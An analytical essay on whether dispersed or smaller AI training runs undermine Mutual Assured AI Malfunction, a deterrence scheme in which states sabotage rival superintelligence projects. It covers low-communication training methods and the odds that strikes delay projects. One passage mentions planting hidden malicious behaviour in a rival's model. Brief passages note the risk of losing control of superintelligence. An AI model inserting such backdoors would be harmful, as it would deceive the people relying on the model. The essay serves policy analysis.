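# The diffuse-target objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

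## What does MAIM threaten, and why does it need large, visible targets?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which states discourage one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang at the time ran the AI data company Scale AI. The acronym alludes to MAD, mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

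Developers train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them in a few enormous datacenters. This computing power is called compute, and it is usually measured by the number of operations performed (FLOP) or the number of chips. A datacenter on that scale is easy to find and hard to protect, and MAIM relies heavily on this. Several critics have pointed out that this may not last. Developers can increasingly divide one training run among distant sites, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability. If AI projects become scattered or small enough, rivals may be unable to find them, or to disable the ones they find. The critics have no shared name for this point, so "diffuse-target objection" is only a convenient label.

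### Why states would sabotage each other

The case for MAIM starts from the claim that a state building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system. If it keeps control, it could gain the means to dominate every other state, and if it loses control, the system would endanger everyone, including its builders. According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, rivals would therefore be likely to threaten or carry out sabotage.

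Hendrycks gave examples in a podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, 2025). A state in control of superintelligence might design a missile defence good enough to blunt an adversary's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It might also learn to locate the submarines on which that ability partly depends. The likeliest path to superintelligence is what the 2025 paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and build their own successors. Hendrycks estimated that OpenAI had roughly 200 researchers, while an automated laboratory might run 100,000 world-class ones, each at 100 times human speed. He also noted that the three most-cited AI researchers all think humans might lose control of the process.

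The case for MAIM also relies on the recursion to explain why a small lead would matter. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring domination, because they put China only about six months behind the United States and think it could probably steal a leading model if it wanted one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming soon after one side automated its AI research. They therefore treat a recursion as the clearest example of an activity that would justify sabotage.

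MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they advocate attacks. They predict that states will threaten sabotage in any case, and they recommend steps to make the resulting standoff more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate from December 2025, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity:

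- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70% likely, in Delaney's judgement).
- Given that expectation, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these estimates give odds of roughly one in four. They are one analyst's guesses, but the breakdown helps show which claims the diffuse-target objection challenges. Delaney raises it against the last claim, since the United States might carry on in underground datacenters or spread training over many sites. The objection also applies to the second claim, because an attack on a scattered project might not delay it by six months.

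### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues use "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival AI project, from covert interference to a strike on a datacenter. Their escalation ladder starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is doing, and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters. The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

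David Abecassis gives two reasons for escalating in steps in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. A mild first step gives the other side a chance to back down. It also lets the attacker find out whether mild steps are enough, which nobody can know beforehand. Hendrycks expects that they usually would be. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he called physical strikes "pretty needless" if states prepared their cyber options well. He also urged governments to put datacenters far from cities so that an attack would not hurt civilians. That advice assumes the target is a facility big enough that someone chooses a site for it, and separate enough from ordinary life that a rival can hit it without hitting anything else.

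### Denial more than retaliation

Under MAD, a state that launches nuclear weapons expects a devastating reply. That reply cannot undo the attack, so its only use is to deter it. Under MAIM, rivals disable an AI project while it is still under way, and the prospect of this is meant to discourage states from attempting one. MAIM's proponents have not always kept pre-emption and retaliation distinct. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their essay for a general audience in TIME, refers to "preemptive sabotage" in one paragraph and to provoking "retaliation" in the next. Hendrycks and Khoja later chose pre-emption, comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

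The difference determines which criticisms of MAIM apply. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work: a clear red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, a known attacker, forces that survive a first strike, a counterattack that almost certainly succeeds, weapons that stay under control, and a shared understanding of all this. They find MAIM weaker or less certain on every one. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test, because a state that pre-empts does not need its forces to survive a first strike, and sabotage can stop a project even if the saboteur is unknown. This answers the criticisms about attribution and surviving forces, but not those about visibility and the likelihood of success, since a pre-emptive attacker must still find the project and be able to wreck it. Wildeford and Delaney bring up distributed computing under those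 last two headings.

Deterrence theory distinguishes denial from punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. In the MIRI essay's example, a country gives weapons to an ally so that an invasion would probably be beaten back. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties beyond the act's failure, such as economic sanctions after an invasion. Abecassis reads MAIM as mainly denial, though the top of its escalation ladder crosses into punishment. Denial tends to be more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may deter very little unless failure is close to certain.

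Sabotage stops a project only if rivals detect it in time and then disable it. If the probability of timely detection is *d*, and the probability of disabling a detected project is *s*, sabotage succeeds with probability *d* × *s*. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81, and a government would think hard before spending a fortune on the project. If both fall to 0.6, the product is 0.36, and the project will more likely than not escape being stopped. The figures are illustrative, but they show how modest drops in both probabilities compound. Deterrence depends on how the government running the project estimates these odds, so a state confident in its concealment may go ahead even when its rivals could have stopped it.

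Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, take the point further in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing has its own disadvantages. The state must spend heavily on hardening, meaning burying, guarding or dispersing its project, which leaves less money for research. Open defiance would also give other states proof of its intentions and grounds for going further. This is a reasonable answer, but its last part relies on the threat of punishment, and the point about spending holds only while hardening stays expensive.

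### Where the argument relies on concentration

In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that sabotage would work, largely because today's datacenters are hard to defend or hide. They write that no one can at present defend an above-ground datacenter from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. A state could bury the facility, but they say this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction and pushes total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They also object to a secret American "Manhattan Project" to race to superintelligence, a plan popular in Washington at the time, on the grounds that satellites would easily observe its desert compound. They expect undeclared datacenters to be visible from orbit as well. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody can hide a trillion-dollar datacenter in a desert, and that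 people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

Hendrycks and Khoja repeated the case six months later and added that a developer could not quickly replace lost chips. They write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily, and that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

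Each of these claims is about big installations. The missile argument has little bearing on a training run spread over fifty ordinary buildings, and the burial costs are for something huge. Other writers on sabotage explicitly tie it to large projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible futures for AI policy, says that large pre-training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage if AI development needs them. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay likewise wrote that states could cripple projects "requiring vast centralization of compute", and granted that governments would have to work to keep projects vulnerable as that requirement eased.

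Hendrycks and colleagues directly acknowledge the problem in only one place in the paper, where they write that AI-assisted inspections could help "in the far future when AI development requires less centralization" or less compute. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), objects that the inspection tools do not exist yet and might arrive only after progress towards superintelligence has passed critical thresholds. Even if an inspection reveals a scattered project, a state must still work out how to disable it.

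### The objection as an argument

Put in steps, the diffuse-target objection runs as follows.

1. MAIM deters a state only if that state expects rivals to detect its project and disable it.
2. Rivals can count on doing both only while such projects depend on a few large sites that take a long time to replace.
3. Multi-site training and gains in algorithmic efficiency are removing those conditions.
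4. The deterrent therefore weakens.

The second step combines several properties that could disappear at different times. Large sites are easy to see, and having few of them keeps the list of targets short. Slow replacement makes the damage last, which matters because sabotage that delays a project by only three weeks achieves almost nothing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the clearest published version of the objection. Their paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), argues against a national race to human-level AI and considers deterrence as an alternative. They observe that AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and chips, and that these advances "do not depend on accumulations of big compute clusters in specific locations", so sabotaging datacenters would not stop them. Together with progress in distributed training, these advances will eventually let a developer go beyond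 today's frontier without any big datacenter, though the paper gives no date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence might slow AI development for a while, and that the extra time could be valuable, but they find it implausible that deterrence would halt development permanently.

In this version of the objection, targets could become more diffuse in two ways. The first is by scattering a training run. Multi-site training splits a single run among several large datacenters joined by fast links, while decentralised training spreads it over many small groups of chips, often with different owners, joined by ordinary internet connections. The second is by shrinking the whole project through better chips and greater algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to reach a given capability). Each affects both what rivals can see and what they can stop.

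| | Seeing the project | Stopping the project |
|---|---|---|
| **Scattering** | Each site is smaller and looks more like ordinary commercial computing, though the total number of chips stays large | Rivals must disable many sites, possibly in several countries, and the run may continue on the rest |
| **Shrinking** | The whole project may fit in an inconspicuous building, with fewer chips and less power to trace | One strike may still be enough, but the developer can replace what it lost sooner and more cheaply |

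Shrinking, unlike scattering, may still leave the leading project with large datacenters. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any fixed capability, but they help everyone who has them, including whoever owns the largest datacenter. A state that fears domination cares mostly about its distance from the leader, and might still find the leader's datacenters where it expects them. A state that fears loss of control also has to worry about smaller projects, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not its builder was ahead.

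## Can frontier AI be trained on scattered or much smaller hardware?

How far scattered or smaller hardware undermines MAIM depends on how large each site must still be and on whether the most advanced projects also come to use less hardware.

### Why training is easiest at one site

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps. At each step, a batch of data is split among groups of chips. Each group calculates a gradient, the set of parameter changes that would make the model fit its share of the data better. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result before any of them starts the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the chips update one another several times a second. One slow or broken chip can hold up all the others, so developers have traditionally packed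 identical chips close together and joined them with very fast links.

Suppose two sites jointly train a model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes. One full exchange of updates is 800 gigabytes, or 6,400 gigabits. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, they need a link of about 640 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). If they exchange updates only once every 100 steps, the data has 1,000 seconds to arrive, and about 6.4 Gbit/s is enough. A good business internet connection could carry that. The research institute Epoch AI puts the speed of such a connection at 10 Gbit/s in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

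The example is simplified. It assumes that the chips keep computing while the data travels. If they stop and wait instead, a faster link is needed to limit the idle time. With more than two sites, each may have to send up to twice as much data, though compression can reduce the amount. Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model and the working data for training. The biggest omission is that the copies drift apart when they exchange updates less often, which may make the finished model worse.

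### Training with fewer exchanges

DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, limits the damage from this drift. Each of *M* sites starts from the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on its own data for many "inner" steps, ending with parameters θₘ. The sites then average their total changes:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

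They treat Δ as if it were a single gradient and apply it in an "outer" step with momentum, meaning part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over. This produces much better models than simply adopting the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review of the field, notes that DiLoCo's inventors could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

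DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but each exchange still comes in one burst. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 successor, divides the parameters into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. Sites still have to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to remove this requirement. A central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. A site that breaks down or falls behind can catch up later.

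*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight datacenters, the method cut the bandwidth needed from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

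These models are small by frontier standards. The detailed comparisons by Douillard, Rush and colleagues stop at 9 billion parameters, and their results for clusters of over a million chips come from simulating failures on far fewer real chips. They find that the quality gap narrows as models grow, which is encouraging for frontier use. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a rival method in which sites agree only approximately, has results up to about a billion parameters.

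### A few more large sites

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two approaches that policy discussions often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central body is in charge. The size of each site matters for sabotage, as well as who runs it. A government could secretly coordinate hundreds of small sites, and its project would have a single owner but physically resemble a volunteer network.

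Large companies already train AI models across multiple sites. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. As a demonstration, NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 across two datacenters about 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, forecast that by 2026 Google would join four campuses in Iowa and Nebraska into a gigawatt-scale cluster, with the farthest campus about 80 km from the rest.

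They do this mainly because of electricity. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to link datacenters across regions. Individual clusters are also still growing. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) described the first phase of a gigawatt-scale cluster that Meta used for its Muse models.

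A hypothetical design by Epoch AI spreads a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300–800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with 4,800 km of fibre. The cluster would contain about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5×10²⁸ FLOP in roughly 100 days. It would not need DiLoCo, because the sites could exchange gradients at every step, about every five seconds, over dedicated cables carrying 6 million Gbit/s. Each exchange would take less than a quarter of a second, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site.

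A saboteur would then face 23 targets instead of one, but all of them would be conspicuous. Even the smallest would draw 300 megawatts and house about 110,000 chips. The design does weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's point that hardening leaves less money for research. Burying a datacenter would be expensive, but the network in Epoch AI's design would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Guards, permits and extra staff would add to that, but dispersal still looks far cheaper than burial.

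Companies may still delay adopting a design like this. Epoch AI expects them to build multi-gigawatt sites first, because long links add points of failure, every location needs its own permits, and a single cluster can run training methods that need heavy communication. However, American grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts, which favors smaller sites. Beyond 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects developers to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. These considerations apply to companies looking for power; a government worried about missiles would have another reason to disperse its hardware and might do so earlier.

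### Many small sites

Decentralised training would be easier to hide, because each site could be tiny. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Up to 20 participants contributed at any one time, most with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and anyone could join without approval. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data but dates from 2023.

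Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10²³ FLOP, using a standard approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, about 140 times as much, and its figures for xAI's Grok 4 imply about 1,000 times as much. Both models came out in 2025, so the difference in compute between Covenant-72B and today's leading models is probably greater.

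A later internet run used a larger model but did much less training. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a 100-billion-parameter model that the company Macrocosmos trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, stopping after about two days because of the cost. The run is of technical interest because it split the model into 16 parts, each small enough for a single older chip, whereas every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model. Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of comparable chips in one datacenter.

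A small conventional cluster can do more than either. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a 535-billion-parameter model. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) gives an expected training time of about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, lists the hardware as 11 NVIDIA racks, which hold 792 chips. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for similar racks, they would draw only about 2 megawatts.

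| Training run | Hardware | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 48 chips in five US datacenters, over the internet | about 6.6×10²⁰ | 1/700 |
| Covenant-72B | Up to 20 groups, most of eight chips, over the internet | about 4.8×10²³ | 1 |
| Marin 535B (planned total) | 792 chips in 11 racks | about 2.7×10²⁴ | 6 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | Large datacenters | about 6.6×10²⁵ | 140 |
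| Grok 4 (estimate) | Large datacenters | about 5×10²⁶ | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 23 linked sites | 5×10²⁸ | 100,000 |

Scattering a run also wastes some compute. Epoch AI cites experiments with DiLoCo in which going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one. Google's newer results show almost no loss with eight sites, so the extra compute needed may be smaller, but both sets of experiments used far fewer than thousands of sites.

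Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet was probably technically feasible but unlikely to happen this decade. The compute used in internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. The difficulty is gathering enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a run of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, less than a third of the compute estimated for GPT-5.

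This difficulty matters much less to a government. A state that controls several hundred thousand chips doesn't need to recruit volunteers, and it can trust its own sites and lay its own cables. The world's chips are also spread across many sites, although a few companies control much of the supply. According to Epoch AI, the largest datacenters at the end of 2025 each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s (an NVIDIA chip used as a common unit), under 2% of the world total of 15.7 million.

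A government that divided 100,000 chips into clusters the size of Marin's would have about 126 sites, each drawing around 2 megawatts. By Epoch AI's extrapolation, a training run across these sites would need about 2.6 times the compute of a centralised one. That is a large increase, but a government that expected its large datacenters to be destroyed might accept it. No one has demonstrated a run like this, and the government would still have to obtain, power and operate all 100,000 chips without its rivals noticing, which a later section discusses. Still, the small size of today's volunteer runs is weak evidence that a state could not manage it.

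### Fewer chips for the same result

Algorithmic progress could reduce the number of chips a training run needs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a roughly threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 of the same chips in two years and about 1,200 in four.

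The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving, so after four years the same run might need from about 130 chips to more than 9,000. Theoretical savings can also shrink in practice. Marin's developers switched from a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, to a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of them. Hall reports that this should have made training 6.7 times faster, but it was 3.6 times faster on the team's chips.

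Large clusters benefit from better algorithms too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone can get more out of the compute they already have, and those with the most compute are likely to reach new capabilities first.

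As a rough calculation, suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold, as Epoch AI found it had been doing. The effective compute of a developer with a fixed set of chips then triples each year, while the leader's grows fifteenfold. After about four and a half years, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match GPT-5, but it would be much further behind the frontier than it is now.

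Kryś and colleagues likewise expect the largest companies to stay ahead, partly because they can quickly adopt any useful technique that decentralised developers invent. The leader will therefore probably keep its large datacenters, but smaller projects may still build AI that is dangerous in itself, such as AI that can take over AI research.

### Does an intelligence recursion need one big cluster?

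Much of the work in an intelligence recursion would be easier to scatter than pretraining, because copies of an AI researcher can work separately and send one another text and code. Hendrycks imagines a laboratory of 100,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. If each wrote 1,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, and sent all of it to other sites, the total would be about 3 Gbit/s, half of what two sites needed in the low-communication example above. Most of the text would not need to be sent between sites.

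The experiments could be scattered too. Salesforce AI Research's *AutoInfra* runs many training experiments from an automated research system in parallel, on separate groups of sometimes as few as four chips. Small experiments can also reveal a lot about large runs. Before starting their 535-billion-parameter model, Marin's developers trained four much smaller ones, using about 1% of the compute planned for the full run. According to Huxiu, these exposed an instability that the team could then fix. Hall reports that an earlier set of Marin models predicted the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

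If automated research works as well as MAIM's proponents expect, it could also raise algorithmic efficiency faster than the historical rate of threefold a year. The project would then need less and less hardware to reach a given level of capability.

Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task, is also well suited to scattered hardware, because generating the attempts takes much of the compute and different machines can do it independently. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run by the company Prime Intellect, more than 800 nodes generated attempts over the internet to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the resulting model seemed to do worse than the original, though the cause may have been unrelated to decentralisation.

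Scattering the work would not reduce the number of chips that 100,000 AI researchers needed, and some discoveries may only show up in very large experiments. The hardest part to scatter is training a successor from scratch. If each generation of AI needs a new pretraining run at frontier scale, the project will keep needing large sites, where rivals know to look. But it may need a large site only once, before the recursion begins, if most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and better use of an existing model.

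## Can a rival still stop a project that is spread out?

A rival that has found every site of a scattered project must still disable enough of the hardware for long enough to matter. Most critics of MAIM argue that sabotage would set the project back by some months or a few years, and that a state hoping for superintelligence would accept the delay and carry on. They rarely claim that the project would escape harm.

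### Rebuilding and moving

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner of a destroyed datacenter could rebuild it or move the training run elsewhere. They add that distributed cloud computing and decentralised training are making AI less dependent on particular facilities. This also weakens the threat of attack, because a government that doubts it would work has less reason to risk retaliation.

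Iran's attack on Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), partly tested both claims. Drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Six months later, AWS said most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). But AWS said it could not recover data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. It was still replacing the damaged equipment.

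Moving therefore went much better than rebuilding. A training run would be harder to move than most of this work. The developer could easily keep a recent copy of the model at another site, along with the working data needed to resume training, but would struggle to find tens of thousands of free chips. Haranas quotes the head of an AWS partner company on how scarce computing capacity has become. A government, unlike a company, could order other users off their chips.

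Russia had fewer alternatives when Ukraine attacked its datacenters in October 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Ukrainian drones took out three datacenters belonging to the internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacenters. Drones later hit Russia's biggest datacenter. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* described the attacks as apparently aimed at Russian AI and reported that a fire had shut down one of Yandex's five large sites. Russian developers were already struggling to get chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russia resembles the concentrated case in which MAIM's proponents expect sabotage to work, while the United States has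 far more hardware to fall back on.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to doubts about sabotage by pointing to how exposed frontier projects are now. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that fixing it would take time and effort a racing state can't easily spare. The slow recovery of AWS supports their view of how long damage lasts.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention multi-site training by name, and their point about cost applies better to some forms of it than to others. Linking a few dozen large sites would cost relatively little, but spreading a project over more than a hundred small ones might take far more compute, a serious handicap in a race.

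### How much of the project must an attacker disable?

A simple calculation shows what scattering does for the defender. Suppose a training run should take 100 days, but an attack at the start destroys a fraction *f* of its chips. If the developer cannot replace them and the rest carry on, the run takes

100 / (1 − *f*) days.

To delay this run by Delaney's threshold of six months (about 180 days), an attacker must destroy about 64% of its chips. If the chips are all at one site, one successful attack is enough. If they are divided equally among 23 sites, the number in Epoch AI's design, the attacker must disable 15 of them. With 126 small sites, the attacker must disable 81.

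The table gives the chance of causing that delay if the attacker tries every site once and each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of disabling any one site | All chips at one site | Chips divided among 23 equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 10% |
| 70% | 70% | about 77% |
| 90% | 90% | more than 99.9% |

Scattering a project protects it well against unreliable attacks, but it makes a serious delay slightly more likely when attacks are reliable, because the project no longer has a chance of escaping untouched. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that nobody can defend an ordinary datacenter from hypersonic missiles, dividing a project among 23 large sites barely improves its odds against an attacker able and willing to strike them all. The main benefit is that the attacker must carry out 15 or more successful strikes on another country's territory, which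 is much closer to starting a war than a single act of sabotage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND analyst Michael Mazarr says the threat behind MAIM "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Stopping a project in one datacenter would require hitting far fewer targets, but hundreds is a plausible number for suppressing a whole country's AI industry. An attacker would need to suppress the whole industry only if the target country's government could give a damaged project other companies' chips.

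Cyberattacks avoid some of these problems, since an attacker could exploit one flaw in shared software to disable many sites at once. The attempts in the table would then not be independent, and 23 sites might be as vulnerable as one. In his MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that such an attack would reach enough of the hardware. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. AI chips may differ from one another and belong to separate organisations. Operators who noticed an attack could also stop it before it spread far, by turning off the power if necessary. Secretly corrupting a training run might achieve even less, because developers watch a model's performance closely and can go back to an earlier copy.

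This argument is stronger for a loose network of companies or volunteers than for a government project. A government would probably buy similar chips for all its sites and run the same software on them, which would make the project easier to manage but give the sites the same weaknesses. Delaney also mentions a kind of sabotage that could work however widely the hardware is spread. China might insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes.

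Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. In his MIRI essay, he says he has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He admits the sample is small, and players in an exercise can only act on their own assumptions about how well sabotage works.

If sabotage merely slows a project, he argues, the attacker must threaten something more to deter a determined state. MAIM would then rely more on punishment and be more likely to end in a wider war. For example, the most extreme option on Delaney's list, a nuclear explosion high above the United States, could damage electronics across the continent, including scattered AI hardware. But it would also cripple much of the country, and the United States might respond with nuclear weapons.

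### How long would a delay last?

One published model of physical strikes estimates how far the loss of compute would set back the United States and China. It measures progress in effective compute, meaning physical compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. It projects how much each country will have, subtracts what an attack would destroy or prevent, and calculates how much later the country would reach a milestone such as superintelligence. It covers single and repeated attacks of different sizes, with and without damage to chip production.

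In the model, attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years overall, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years. A single round of strikes on datacenters has surprisingly little effect, even if it destroys more than 90% of a country's existing compute, because the country is expected to add more compute each year than it did the year before. Disrupting chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but it works best early, because the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs by the time superintelligence is close. Repeated attacks on new datacenters have the largest effect but are the hardest to sustain.

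These results partly support Hendrycks and Khoja's point about fragile chip supplies. Scattering a project does not create more chip factories, so it offers little protection against a shortage. But governments will have the clearest evidence of a dangerous project only when most of the chips are already in place.

The defender can also recover much of the lost time by pooling its remaining compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the country's surviving and future compute to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for AI research and development. Pooling nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on datacenters and chip production. After some weaker attacks, the leading company has more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

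A government can pool its country's ordinary datacenters into a reserve for the country's leading AI project. The reserve could be large, since even the largest datacenters hold only a small share of the world's AI compute. Low-communication training would make it more useful, because the government could combine chips where they are instead of moving them to a new site. This part of the diffuse-target objection doesn't require anyone to build a hidden network in advance.

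The model makes two important assumptions. First, the defender keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to continue building. But investors and insurers might abandon projects that had become military targets, and the government might not replace all of their money, which would make the delays longer than the model suggests. Second, most new compute continues to go into very large clusters. Even then, the attacker would have to hit at least several dozen sites to cause a delay of several years. If developers dispersed their hardware, destroying a given share of it would cause about the same delay but require many more successful attacks.

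The model leaves out cyberattacks and economic pressure. It also cannot show whether the defender would give up after a first strike, which MAIM's proponents are counting on. Its results are most informative about a government that has already decided to continue almost regardless of the consequences.

### Would a few years be enough?

Sabotage also leaves most existing knowledge intact. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence can only be temporary because algorithms and hardware keep improving. A partial answer is that destroying chips should also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. The strike model includes this effect.

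If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need only about 3,700 after a three-year delay. Even if the attack halved the pace of improvement, the run would need only about 19,000. A rival attempting a second round of sabotage would then face a smaller project, which its owner could more easily divide among ordinary buildings.

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to prevent a destabilising race for some years, until states can set up a more stable and verifiable arrangement. They do not claim that it could hold indefinitely. *Against racing to AGI* also sees value in extra time, so the disagreement is more about what states would do with that time than about whether sabotage could provide it.

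The time available may be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If superintelligence were otherwise due at the end of 2028, a three-year delay would postpone it to the end of 2031. By then states would need working inspection methods and an agreement to use them, which they might have to negotiate soon after one had bombed another.

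Short timelines also help MAIM, because the project would have little time to connect new sites to the grid or scale up training over the internet. If an intelligence recursion begins in 2027 or 2028, it will probably start in datacenters that already exist or are under construction. Scattering is therefore less of a problem for a first attempt at sabotage than for keeping the project stopped afterwards.

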